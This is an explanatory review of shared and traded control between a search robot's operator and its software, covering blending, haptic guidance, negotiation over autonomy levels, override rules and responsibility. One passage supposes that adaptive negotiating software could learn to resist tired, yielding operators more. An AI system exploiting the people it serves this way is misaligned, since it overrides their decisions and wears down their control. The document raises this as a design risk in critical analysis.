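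The search robot's operator talks on the radio for much of the mission, and their voice might also reveal how busy they are. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) presents a method for estimating workload from speech and evaluates it in several experiments with people. Using these estimates to change how the robot behaves is a further step. The robot also couldn't infer from high workload alone whether the operator wants help, because inspecting a hazard sign can be demanding too.

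### Measuring disagreement directly

Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, do calculate a measure of conflict, but for shared control. One score compares the direction of the person's commands with the direction of the software's. It is 0 when both push the same way, 0.5 when they push at right angles and 1 when they push in opposite directions. A second score measures how much the commands differ in strength. They use both scores to calculate a conflict index between 0 and 1, and the software moves its goal towards the person's goal faster when the index is high.

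In Varga and colleagues' simulation, the person's and the software's goals started 0.6 units apart, and the software's goal gradually moved to the person's. They report that the index fell to zero, but their printed formula can't produce a value below 0.5. Changing the sign of one term would fix this, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

A similar comparison could warn the search robot's control switcher of a conflict before a hand-off. While the operator drives, the planner could calculate the command it would give and compare it with the joystick command. If the two pointed in opposite directions, this could indicate that the operator would resist a takeover. The index measures disagreement at one moment, so it wouldn't count the repeated overrides that make up a conflict for control.

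No people took part in the simulation, and the software was given the simulated person's goal from the start. On a real search robot, the operator would have to enter the goal, or the software would have to estimate it from their driving. If the estimate were wrong, the software would give way in favour of a destination the operator didn't want.

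## Does mixing the two sides' commands remove the conflict?

Shared control avoids the sudden switch of a hand-off, because both sides' commands act on the robot all the time. A common way to combine them is a weighted average, called a linear blend:

u = a × human command + (1 − a) × software command

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and a is the operator's weight, from 0 to 1. If a is 0.7 and the operator steers 20 degrees left while the software steers straight ahead, the robot turns 14 degrees left. The arbitration rule sets a, which can stay constant or change during the task. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending, in which one side has all the weight. A designer could therefore make a hand-off to the software less sudden by lowering a from 1 to 0 over a few seconds.

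*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) applies blending to robots like the search robot. Its software smoothly mixes obstacle-avoiding commands with the operator's. Some earlier systems instead interrupted or overrode operator commands that would have caused a collision.

In a pure blend, neither side takes control from the other, so they can't repeatedly override each other as they do in a conflict for control. But the operator and the software can still work against each other, and the robot may then do something that suits neither.

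### Two safe commands and a collision

Suppose a pillar stands in the search robot's way, and the robot must turn at least 20 degrees to either side to miss it. The operator steers 30 degrees left, but the software steers 30 degrees right because that route is slightly shorter.

| Operator's weight a | Blended steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° left | Passes the pillar |
| 0.75 | 15° left | Hits the pillar |
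| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Hits the pillar |
| 0.25 | 15° right | Hits the pillar |
| 0 | 30° right | Passes the pillar |

Either command is safe on its own, but mixing them with any weight between one sixth and five sixths causes a collision. With equal weights, the operator would have to steer 70 degrees left to get the 20 degrees the robot needs.

This also happens in simulations. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a search for situations in which a robot arm fails when a person's commands are blended with its own. The search found collisions even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly, because the two sets of commands sometimes pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle.

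In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) describes a dilemma in choosing the weights. Similar weights can make the blend unsafe. Giving the software a much larger weight overrides the operator even if they had chosen a safe route, while giving the operator a much larger weight leaves them without help. Trautman also proves that when either side has more than one plausible route, a linear blend is generally not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator.

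His alternative is for the software to keep several safe routes as candidates and favour those close to the operator's command. Suppose the software rates the right-hand route around the pillar at 0.6 and the left-hand one at 0.4. It multiplies each rating by an agreement term, such as e^(−d²/1800), where d is the route's difference in degrees from the operator's command. The left-hand route matches the command and keeps its 0.4. The right-hand route is 60 degrees away and drops to 0.08, so the robot goes left, as the operator intended.

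Trautman ran no experiments. The method also depends on the software having a suitable route to choose. If all its routes lead to the centre of the room, none will suit an operator driving to a hazard sign by the wall.

Another option is to keep the blend but check the blended command before it reaches the motors. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, tested such a safety filter on a simulated robot arm. The filter searches for a movement that follows the blended command closely while keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. Ten people in virtual reality used the arm to put three cubes in a basket among obstacles. They did this with and without blending, and with three ways of handling obstacles: the filter, a softer penalty for getting too close, and no collision avoidance.

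Without the filter, blending tended to increase collisions. Adding the filter to the blend reduced them, but there were fewer still with the filter alone. Blending therefore doesn't seem to have made the arm safer. Guler and colleagues call these results trends because the sample was too small for firm comparisons. Some participants preferred no assistance, and others preferred having both the blend and the filter.

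A filter also doesn't select which way to go. If the blended command pointed straight at the pillar, the filter might just stop the robot in front of it.

### Assistance that is forceful and wrong

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) introduced a general framework called policy blending. The software predicts what the operator wants to do, works out how to do it, and then blends the resulting command with the operator's. If the prediction is right, both commands serve the same goal.

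Some researchers suggest that the software's weight in the mixed command should depend on its confidence in its prediction of which object the operator wants. In their experiment, confidence grew as the operator's input got closer to the predicted object. In the timid mode, the software's weight rose with confidence but never reached full control. In the aggressive mode, the software took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold.

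Eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their own arms. In both modes, they had to make it grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the tasks, the software had the correct target. In the other half, it treated whichever object was closer to the person's current input as the target, so it had the wrong target until the person had moved far enough towards the right one.

The average task took about 28 seconds, but tasks with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than tasks with a right one. The aggressive mode was significantly slower than the timid mode when the software was wrong, but faster for every participant when the software was right and the object was hard to reach. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive assistance would save time overall only if the software was wrong in less than 16% of cases.

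That figure depends on how much time a wrong prediction wastes, so it won't be the same for a search robot. But it is a demanding standard. The intent-recognition method that Panagopoulos and colleagues tested in 2021 predicted the wrong place between 6% and 35% of the time when operators didn't click on the map.

Participants who saw the arm heading for the wrong object quickly moved against it. This lowered the software's confidence and therefore the weight given to its commands, so the arm began to follow the participants again. Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that a person can always find a command to move a robot under blended control out of a standstill, unless the software exactly cancels every command the person could give. The proof doesn't show that the command is easy to find or that the resulting movement is safe.

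Pushing back also requires the person to notice the problem. Some participants followed the arm's movements without realising that they were no longer in control. *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (sic), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that participants said they didn't trust the aggressive mode once they had seen the robot make a mistake. They also couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

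A single weight can be too crude even when the prediction is correct. Bowman and Zhang point out in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation* that one weight for all of an arm's directions of movement can give the software too much influence in some directions and too little in others, so they set a separate weight for each. On the search robot, the software could similarly have a lot of influence over speed and little over steering.

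### Feeling the disagreement

An operator who pushes the joystick left and sees the robot go straight has to work out why. Haptic shared control lets the operator feel what the software is doing. A motor pushes the joystick or steering wheel towards the position the software has calculated, and the vehicle follows the actual position of the control. The software steers if the operator relaxes, but the operator can take over by holding the control against the force.

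Suppose the motor in the search robot's joystick pushes with 0.1 newtons for every degree between the stick's direction and the software's. At the pillar, the operator holds the stick 30 degrees left while the software steers 30 degrees right. The 60-degree difference produces a force of 6 newtons on the operator's hand, roughly the weight of a 600-gram object. The robot still goes 30 degrees left, so it passes the pillar.

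de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether this is a good way to drive a car. Abbink argues that continuous force keeps drivers involved and lets them feel the limits of the automation. In a simulator study from 2008, drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane when a sensor failed just before a curve, while all the drivers using full automation left the road.

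De Winter replies that the benefits in ordinary driving are small. On a narrow simulated road, for example, drivers were 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane on average with haptic assistance and 8.7 centimetres without it. He also expects the driver and the software to turn the wheel in opposite directions when the driver wants to overtake and the software is set to stay in the lane. Software can predict what the driver is about to do, but it will sometimes be wrong. When the forces are too weak to feel, the driver may not know whether the system is on.

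The paper ends in agreement that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading it works better in simple ones. This conclusion is about cars, whose drivers can feel the road. A search robot's operator feels only the force on the joystick, and might not be able to tell from it whether the software is avoiding an obstacle or heading for the wrong room.

Two experiments suggest how to reduce the opposing forces. In *The Effect of Trial-by-trial Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, de Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2016) had 12 people repeat the same movement with guidance. Conflicts fell when the software adjusted its path after each attempt. Starting with a path based on the person's own movements also helped but didn't remove the conflicts, because people changed their preferred path once they had guidance. de Jonge and colleagues recommend adaptation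 for repetitive tasks, but searching an unfamiliar building usually isn't repetitive.

The second experiment, in a driving simulator, compared two haptic controllers. According to *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, the newer one reduced conflicts by a factor of 2.3 and the force drivers used on the wheel by a factor of 3.2. One of the main reasons was that its path fitted how drivers intended to enter curves. In both experiments, conflict fell because the software's path moved closer to the person's. Force on the controls can reveal that the person and the software disagree, but not which of them is right.

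### Where the disagreement starts

Two commands can conflict for very different reasons. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* (Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink, 2016) identifies five possible sources of conflict. The examples here apply them to the search robot.

| Source of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The operator is driving to a hazard sign, and the software to the centre of the room. |
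| Information gathering | The operator sees a glass door on the camera, but the laser scanner misses it. |
| Information processing | Both detect a hanging plastic sheet, but the software classifies it as a wall. |
| Decision-making | Both steer around the same pillar, but on different sides. |
| Action implementation | Both pass the pillar on the left, but the operator turns more sharply. |

Blending works best for the last kind of conflict, because a turn between two safe turns on the same side of the pillar is usually safe too. It helps much less with the others, because a point halfway between the hazard sign and the centre of the room is useless, and a robot that approaches the glass door at half speed will still hit it.

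Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink also argue that conflict isn't always bad. It is a nuisance and can make performance worse when the person is right, but it can warn the person or correct a mistake when the machine is right. A design that removes every conflict would therefore remove some useful warnings.

### Moving the software's goal

Varga and colleagues address conflicts of intent by changing the software's goal instead of its weight, and their simulation shows why this can help. The simulated robot is a point on a flat surface, both sides have a weight of 0.5, and their goals are 0.6 units apart. Each side pulls the robot towards its own goal. The pull grows with distance from that goal, by 7.3 per unit for the simulated person and 5.2 for the software.

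If neither goal moves, the robot comes to rest where the pulls cancel, 0.25 units from the person's goal and 0.35 from the software's, since 7.3 × 0.25 and 5.2 × 0.35 are both about 1.8. Both sides are still pulling. A real operator could get the robot to their goal by aiming 0.43 units beyond it, but would first have to work out that this was necessary.

Leaving out some small constants that prevent division by zero, the formulas for the model's two scores are:

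opposition = ½ × (1 − cos θ)

effort mismatch = |h − s| ÷ (h + s)

Here θ is the angle between the two commands, and h and s are the strengths of the person's and the software's commands. The model also reduces the opposition score when both commands are very weak. It then combines the scores into the conflict index, c:

z = 1 ÷ (h² + s² + 0.01) + 4 × opposition + 4 × effort mismatch

c = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

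Every term in z is positive or zero, so the printed index can't fall below 0.5. The table compares the printed index with a likely correction, which puts a minus sign on the first term.

| Commands | Index as printed | Index with the sign changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, strength 2 each | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Right angles, strength 2 each | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Same direction, strengths 3 and 1 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
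| Same direction, strength 2 each | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Same direction, strength 0.01 each | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As printed, the index is highest when both sides have almost stopped giving commands. Changing the sign fixes this case, but the index is still close to 0.5 when both sides push equally hard in the same direction.

The index determines how fast the software gives way. Every 0.025 seconds, the software's goal moves towards the person's by a fraction λ of the remaining distance:

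new software goal = (1 − λ) × old software goal + λ × person's goal

λ = 0.02 × c

At the highest possible index, the software's goal moves 2% of the remaining distance per step and closes half the gap in about 0.9 seconds. At an index of 0.5, it moves 1% per step and takes about 1.7 seconds. If the hazard sign in the office building were three metres from the centre of the room, the goal would be 1.5 metres from the sign after one or two seconds, and the software would soon be helping the operator reach the sign.

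The index may contribute little to this result. With the printed formula, full agreement only halves the speed at which the software gives way. Over the seven seconds that Varga and colleagues plotted, the software's goal would close at least 94% of the gap whatever commands the two sides gave. They compared their rule only with software that never gives way. Comparing it with software that gives way at a constant rate would show whether measuring conflict makes any difference.

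The simulation assumes that the software has the operator's correct goal. If the operator should decide, the software could therefore adopt that goal at once by setting λ to 1. Moving gradually makes more sense when the software's estimate of the goal is uncertain, but the model doesn't include that uncertainty.

The rule would do nothing at the pillar because the operator and the software are both driving to the far end of the corridor, so there is no gap between their goals to close. The index would be high because their commands point in different directions, but the robot would drive into the pillar if both commands had equal weight. The index is calculated from commands alone, so it can't distinguish a conflict over goals from a conflict over the route.

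The simulated person kept the same goal and way of steering throughout, so only the software yielded. A real operator might push harder when the robot resists, or change their mind halfway. Varga and colleagues plan experiments with people and more complex ways to negotiate over goals.

That is reasonable only if the person is right. Suppose a delayed camera picture hides an open stairwell that is marked on the robot's map. The operator drives towards it, and the software steers away. Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink consider this kind of conflict desirable, because the opposing command could prevent a fall. Under the goal-yielding rule, however, the conflict would make the software's goal move towards the operator's more quickly, and within a few seconds the software would also steer towards the stairwell.

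## Can the operator and the robot negotiate who has control?

When an operator and a robot's software disagree about the level of autonomy, they could negotiate before control changes hands instead of overriding each other afterwards. Chiou and colleagues suggested this after their experiment in the office building, drawing on research into self-driving cars that negotiate evasive manoeuvres. The operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the control switcher could insist on a hand-off in a critical situation. Either side can give way in a negotiation, unlike in the blended control where only the software's goal changes.

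### Asking for consent

In the simplest protocol, a consent-based trade, one side proposes a change of autonomy level, and the change happens only if the other side agrees. Suppose the search robot's operator has stopped to read a hazard sign, and the control switcher detects poor progress. Instead of taking over, it shows a proposal to switch to self-navigation. The operator refuses and keeps reading, with no conflict for control.

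The protocol works less well when the operator is too busy to answer, because the robot then stands still. The software could repeat its proposal every few seconds, but the operator would then have to deal with repeated interruptions instead of repeated takeovers.

Another drawback of a strict version is that both sides must consent to a change of control, which favours whichever side already has it. If the software is driving towards a glass door that the laser scanner can't detect, the operator can't take back the joystick unless the software agrees.

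According to Rothfuß (2022), in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, Owan and colleagues proposed a consent procedure in 2017 that uses time limits to handle missing answers. If the two sides haven't agreed when time runs out, a fixed order of priority for the task determines who prevails. An earlier design by Mercier and colleagues also used fixed priorities to assign resources, such as the robot's wheels, to either side. Fixed priorities guarantee a result, but they don't account for how much the outcome matters to each side on a particular occasion.

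### Offers and falling demands

Rothfuß, an engineer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, developed a negotiation method that does take this into account, and worked with Chiou's laboratory in Birmingham to test it on a simulated robot. An offer is a choice of autonomy level, so a robot with two levels has two possible offers, teleoperation and self-navigation. Each side gives each option a value between 0 and 1 and keeps these values hidden from the other.

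Each side also has a demand, which is the lowest value it will currently settle for. The demand starts at the value of the side's favourite option and falls to zero at a deadline T:

A(t) = m × (1 − (t/T)^(1/b))

Here m is the value of the favourite option and b is the concession rate. With b = 1, the demand falls steadily. With a higher b, most of the fall comes early, and with a lower b, the demand stays high until shortly before the deadline.

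The negotiation then goes through these steps:

1. Each side offers its favourite option. If both offer the same one, they have agreed.
2. If not, each side keeps its offer until its demand has fallen to the value of its next-best option, and then offers that one. This is a concession, and neither side may withdraw it.
3. A side accepts as soon as the other has offered something at least as good as its own current offer.

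Negotiation programs usually exchange offers in turn or at the same time, but Rothfuß lets either side make an offer at any time, because people don't respond on a schedule. If there are only two options, the first concession ends the negotiation.

Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds. The operator assigns a value of 1 to keeping the joystick (teleoperation) and 0.4 to self-navigation. The software assigns 1 to self-navigation and 0.3 to teleoperation. A side that values the other's option at v gives way after 10 × (1 − v)^b seconds.

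| Operator's b | Software's b | Operator would give way at | Software would give way at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 s | 7 s | Self-navigation after 6 s |
| 1 | 2 | 6 s | 4.9 s | Teleoperation after 4.9 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.7 s | 7 s | Teleoperation after 7 s |

When both demands fall at the same rate, the operator concedes first, because conceding loses the operator 0.6 and would lose the software 0.7. In the other two rows the values are the same, but the operator gets the joystick because the software concedes sooner or the operator is more stubborn. The result therefore depends on each side's firmness as well as the stakes. Even the first result is fair only if 0.1 means the same amount on both scales, which the method does not ensure.

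A third option would make a compromise possible. Suppose the software could also drive at half speed, which the operator values at 0.7 and the software at 0.8. With b = 1 for both, the software offers half speed after 2 seconds and the operator accepts after 3, so neither side gets its worst result. Agreement takes half as long as with two options.

### When the obstacle is three seconds away

Suppose the operator is driving at 0.4 metres per second with a delayed camera picture, and the laser scanner detects a pipe 1.2 metres ahead. The robot will reach the pipe in 3 seconds. In the example with two options, a demand with b = 1 is still 0.7 after 3 seconds, and one with b = 2 is 0.45. Neither side has given way by then in any row of the table, so the operator still has control when the robot hits the pipe.

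A shorter deadline would help only if the operator could keep up with it. With b = 1 for both sides, the operator gives way after 60% of the available time, so the deadline would have to be about 3.3 seconds to produce an agreement one second before the collision. The operator would then have about two seconds to notice the proposal, look for the pipe and decide. Many drivers in the takeover studies needed longer than that to take the wheel.

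Making the software concede faster would be worse, because it would leave the joystick with the person who is driving into the pipe. With the original deadline, the software would need a concession rate above 3.4 to give way within 3 seconds.

The software could instead stop the robot first and negotiate afterwards. A slow ground robot can usually do this, and both levels of autonomy are still available once it has stopped. But the robot would be stopped without the operator's consent, so the designer has to give the software that authority separately, before any negotiation begins.

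### How the tested version set its values

The version that Rothfuß tested adds negotiation to Chiou and colleagues' speed-based switcher. It uses the switcher's measure of poor progress, scaled to an error g between 0 and 1, to value the current level:

value of the current level = 1 − g

value of the other level = 0.8

Rothfuß describes the constant 0.8 as a simplification, because it is hard to predict how well the robot would do at a level it isn't using. The constant combines some reluctance to change with some hope that a change would help. The software therefore favors changing levels when the error is above 0.2.

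The deadline was 4 seconds. The software gives way once its demand has fallen by more than the difference d between the two values, which happens after 4 × d^b seconds. (One printed inequality in the thesis implies the reverse, but the explanation around it is clear.) With b = 1, the method gives these results:

| Error g | Value of current level | Value of other level | Software's preference | Software gives way after |
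|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Keep the level | 0.8 s |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | None | 0 s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Change the level | 1.2 s |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Change the level | 3.2 s |

The difference never exceeds 0.8, so the software always gives way before the deadline. Although the two sides are formally equal in this negotiation, an operator who holds out for 3.2 seconds always wins.

The values have the same flaw as the original switcher, so when the operator stops at a hazard sign, the error rises and the software takes longer to concede. The software also gives teleoperation a constant value of 0.8, whether the operator is watching closely or has left the screen. Negotiation therefore doesn't correct the software's mistake about the task, but it lets the operator refuse before control moves.

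### Ten operators and two switchers

Rothfuß and the Birmingham researchers compared this version with the original switcher in a simulated search and rescue arena of about 720 square metres. Ten experienced robot operators each did one run with each switcher, and half started with the negotiating one.

The researchers designed two of the arena's six areas to provoke conflicts. In each, participants found a victim and had to leave the planned route to inspect three red balls nearby. In a third area, noise disturbed the laser scanner for 15 seconds, and in a fourth, participants added three-digit numbers for 15 seconds.

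With the negotiating switcher, a button press only started a negotiation or made an offer. The screen showed a picture of each level, with the software's choice in blue and the operator's in orange. A bar showed how much time was left. When they agreed on a level, it turned green.

| Measure | Original switcher | Negotiating switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion time | 238.4 s | 231.4 s |
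| Collisions, all participants | 18 | 8 |
| Collisions during conflicts or negotiations | 12 | 1 |
| Other collisions | 6 | 7 |
| Average conflicts or negotiations per run | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Average workload score | 51.7 | 38.8 |

The collision counts are the best evidence for negotiation. Seven participants had fewer collisions with the negotiating switcher, three had the same number and none had more. If the switchers were equally safe, the chance of all seven differences going the same way would be 1 in 64. The whole difference came from collisions during disputes, when negotiation ought to help.

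The count of conflicts is less informative. A button press couldn't override the other side during the negotiating runs, so the researchers counted negotiations that settled what would otherwise have become a conflict. By that count, there were almost as many disagreements as before, so the negotiating switcher changed how disagreements ended but didn't prevent many of them. Negotiating doesn't seem to have taken much time. At 4 seconds each, the average of 7.1 negotiations per run could take up at most 28 seconds, and the average run was slightly shorter than before.

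Eight of the ten participants reported a lower workload with the negotiating switcher, and participants tended to find it less intrusive. However, they filled in both workload questionnaires after finishing both runs, so they could compare the two switchers directly and may have exaggerated the difference. Because the sample was small, Rothfuß reports averages and trends instead of firm statistical conclusions.

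The experiment also doesn't show which part of the design helped. The negotiating switcher warned operators, displayed the software's preference, let operators refuse, and lowered its demands over time. A simpler switcher that announced each change with a four-second countdown and let the operator cancel it might have prevented just as many collisions. Testing the simpler switcher would show whether the concession formula contributes anything.

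### Learning how firm the other side is

In the robot experiment, the software used the same rules for every operator. *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* (Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues, 2020) had already described software that learns how the other side negotiates and adjusts its own firmness. It starts with many possible combinations of the other side's priorities and concession rate. Each new offer makes some combinations more likely and rules out others.

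The software then chooses the concession rate that should give it the best combination of a good result and a quick agreement. It does this by maximising:

value of the expected result × δ^(time until agreement)

Here δ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value penalises long negotiations more. The software changes its concession rate only gradually while its estimate of the other side is still uncertain.

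Rothfuß and colleagues tested the model in a simulation of a self-driving car approaching a junction. The car's software wanted to reach the destination quickly, while the simulated passenger wanted to avoid delays at the junction itself. Their formulas give these values:

| Direction | Time to destination | Delay at the junction | Value to the software | Value to the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
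| Left | 390 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Straight on | 140 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Right | 80 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Without adaptation, the passenger and the software agreed to go straight on, the passenger's first choice. With adaptation, the software became firmer and the passenger gave way, so the car turned right, the worst of the three options for the passenger. The value to the software rose from 0.57 to 1, but the value to the passenger fell from 1 to 0.2, and the combined value fell from 1.57 to 1.2.

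The change demonstrates that the model can adapt, as Rothfuß and colleagues say, but it also shows a risk in the formula, which counts only the value to the software. On a search robot, software with this objective could learn which operators give way easily and then hold out longer against them. A tired operator might give way most often and so face the most resistance. Including an estimate of the value to the operator in the formula would reduce this risk, but the estimate could be wrong.

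The software would also learn little from each negotiation on a robot with two levels of autonomy, because the negotiation ends after a single concession. In the driving simulation, each side could attach one of three intensities to an offer, which gave the software more evidence. On the robot, it would probably have to learn over many negotiations with the same operator.

No people took part in the 2020 simulation. In a separate study, Rothfuß later found that the falling-demand formula described people's concessions well. He also developed a second method based on a game called the war of attrition, in which the penalty for holding out keeps growing and the side that endures longer wins. In a driving simulator, he compared both methods with designs in which either the person or the software always leads. He concludes that his two experiments provide first evidence for treating the person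 and the software as equals.

### Fewer disagreements to settle

Software can also reduce conflicts by proposing changes the operator already agrees with. Ramesh and colleagues tested this in their 2023 experiment, which involved no negotiation. Their switching software predicted problems ahead instead of waiting until the robot made poor progress. They divided the planned route into areas with laser noise, uneven ground, both, or neither. A table based on earlier simulations listed how well the robot should cope with each kind of area at each level of autonomy. When the robot entered an area, the software chose the level with the better score.

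Fifteen people drove a simulated robot with this switcher and with the original speed-based one while judging whether pairs of objects were identical. Data from 14 of them were usable. Participants said "conflict" aloud whenever they disagreed with a change and overrode it. The experimenter separately counted each time a participant reversed a change by the software within two seconds.

| Average per run | Original switcher | Predictive switcher | Statistically significant? |
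|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, counted by experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Conflicts, reported by participants | 3.9 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Changes of level | 13.7 | 11.8 | No |
| Completion time | 170.9 s | 177.8 s | No |
| Time in teleoperation | 36% | 45% | Yes |
| Response time for object pairs | 7.9 s | 10.4 s | Yes |
| Workload score | 50.0 | 46.7 | No |

By the experimenter's count, conflicts fell by about two thirds. Nine of the 14 participants preferred the predictive switcher, four had no preference and one preferred the original. However, participants drove more themselves and took longer over the object pairs.

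The original switcher produced 2.3 conflicts per minute in this experiment, 2.2 in Rothfuß's experiment and 2.1 in the 2022 trial of the hierarchical switcher. The arenas and counting methods differed, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests the conflicts weren't peculiar to one experiment. All three experiments used simulated arenas with deliberate difficulties, so the rate in a real search could be quite different.

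The predictive switcher had an important advantage in the comparison because the researchers had told it which kind of problem each area contained. The original switcher didn't have this information. In an unfamiliar building, the software would have to recognise laser noise or rough ground in advance, and its mistakes could bring the conflicts back. The participant who preferred the original switcher said that its silly mistakes were easy to correct, whereas the predictive one might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect".

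A robot could use both prediction and negotiation, because they deal with different parts of the problem. With the predictive switcher, operators still overrode the software about twice per run, and negotiation could settle those disagreements before control switches.

### Negotiating over the path

Newer work from Karlsruhe applies negotiation to the robot's path instead of its level of autonomy. In *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann describe a robot that accompanies hospital patients to examination rooms. The person and the robot repeatedly negotiate the next short stretch of movement. Schneider et al. point out that negotiation methods traditionally use deadlines to put pressure on both sides, but many technical tasks have no natural deadline. A search robot standing in front of a sign has none either. The four-second deadline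 in Rothfuß's experiment came from an estimate of people's reaction times, not from the task.

*Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid* (Schneider, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a powered device that helps people get out of bed. It compares negotiation with a method in which the person changes the device's planned path by pushing against it. A simulated person needed less effort to communicate the desired path by negotiating than by pushing. This is a reason to test the device with people, but it is not evidence of how real patients would negotiate or how hand-offs would work on a remotely operated robot.

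### If nobody gives way

Rothfuß proves that his method always produces an agreement before the deadline if both sides follow the formula and never concede at the same moment, and if at least one of them values its worst option above zero. The last condition matters because that side's demand will then reach the value of its worst option before time runs out. Real operators don't follow a formula and may refuse to concede, but a designer can still guarantee an agreement by making the software always give way in time, as it did in the experiment.

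This guarantee gives the operator final authority. Rothfuß acknowledges this, and says the war of attrition has the opposite effect, because software that uses it may never give way. He concludes that equal authority is impossible whenever the two sides can't agree, and that this is also true between two people or two programs.

The designer therefore has to choose a rule for deadlocks. The table applies four possible rules to three situations in which the operator has the joystick.

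| Rule | Operator is reading a hazard sign | Operator is driving towards a stairwell hidden by a delayed picture | Operator has collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current level | Inspection continues | Robot falls | Robot stands still |
| Operator prevails | Inspection continues | Robot falls | Robot stands still |
| Software prevails | Robot drives away from the sign | Robot turns away | Search continues |
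| Robot stops | Inspection continues until the robot needs to move | Robot stops at the edge | Robot stands still |

None of the rules works well in all three situations. The first two rules differ only when the software is driving. Keeping the current level would then stop the operator from taking the joystick back.

In Rothfuß's model, a negotiation starts once both sides have made an offer, so the formulas don't cover an operator who makes none, such as the collapsed operator. If the designer counts silence as refusal, the software doesn't take over when the operator most needs it to. If silence counts as agreement, an operator who is looking at a paper floor plan can lose control without having seen the proposal.

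### Override and responsibility

A permanent human override would let the operator take control at any time and keep it until they chose to give it back. The main argument for it is that the operator often knows things about the mission's purpose that the software doesn't, such as why a sign is worth reading. An override would also end a conflict over control with one button press, because the software couldn't take control back. And the operator would always know what the button does, which isn't true of a negotiation whose result depends on hidden values and concession rates.

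*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* similarly recommends that users of software agents be able to restrict an agent's choices without specifying every action. It also argues that an agent with more autonomy must still respect the limits a user has chosen. For the search robot, this could mean that before the mission starts, the operator puts a certain room off limits, and the software is not allowed to reopen the question later.

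An override does not always make it clear who is responsible, even though a person made the last decision. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) explains why using the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and requires people to remain in control of critical decisions. On the account it adopts, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands and accepts their responsibility.

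A person with a stop button may not meet these conditions. Methnani and colleagues point out that someone can be present but lack the information to influence the system sensibly, or control only some of its parts. If an operator has three seconds to prevent a fall and is looking at a picture that is two seconds old, they have the authority to stop the robot but hardly any chance to use it well. Blaming the operator for the fall would overlook the people who designed the robot to depend on an impossible reaction.

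This is also the strongest reason to let software act when the person is absent or too slow. Methnani and colleagues warn that assuming a person can take over immediately in a high-risk situation can lead to system failure. They support letting the software transfer control when the person is unresponsive, under extreme stress or otherwise unable to think clearly. A robot that loses its radio link halfway across a room can't reach its operator, who would probably want it to return to where the link last worked.

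Software can act without leaving a gap in responsibility. Methnani and colleagues recommend defining beforehand which people and systems may take over what, and under which conditions. If the rescue team has decided that the robot may drive back by itself after ten seconds without a link, the team is responsible for that rule, and the manufacturer is responsible for whether the robot follows it. Methnani and colleagues' further claim that variable autonomy ensures meaningful human control is too strong, because a robot can change levels often without anybody having decided who answers for the changes. Their worked example is about credit decisions, so it doesn't test the claim on a robot.

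Negotiation complicates responsibility. Suppose the operator concedes as the time bar runs out, and the software then drives the robot into a hole. A log would show that the operator agreed, but the operator may have pressed the button only to get rid of the countdown. The log would also lack the software's reasons, because under these protocols the operator and the software exchange only their choices. Recording what was on the screen and how long the operator had to decide would help investigators judge whether the agreement was genuine.

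The arguments for the two approaches mostly apply to different situations, so a designer can combine them. An operator who is steering or has just refused a proposal could always override the software's choice of route. The software could have standing permission to stop the robot before a collision, but permission to drive it only after the link is lost or the operator has not responded for a set time. The operator could take back control at any time.

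Such a combination depends on detecting the operator's absence, and the software will sometimes get this wrong. A false alarm does less harm if the software first prompts the operator for a sign of attention, such as a touch of the joystick, and, if there is no response, starts with an action that is easy to undo. Stopping is usually easy to undo, but a robot that stops in a doorway can block the rescue team's way out, so the people who write the rule also have to decide where the robot may stop.

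## What should the robot tell the operator, and does it help?

An operator needs information from the robot to decide whether to accept a hand-off, refuse it or reverse it. Suppose the search robot is navigating by itself when it gets stuck at a doorway, and the control switcher is about to return the joystick to the operator. The screen could show any of these messages:

- Self-navigation is on.
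- Joystick control starts in five seconds.
- An object that is not on the map blocks the doorway.

The messages about the current mode and the coming switch provide transparency, which means making the robot's state, mode and intentions visible. The message about the doorway is an explanation because it gives the reason for a particular decision.

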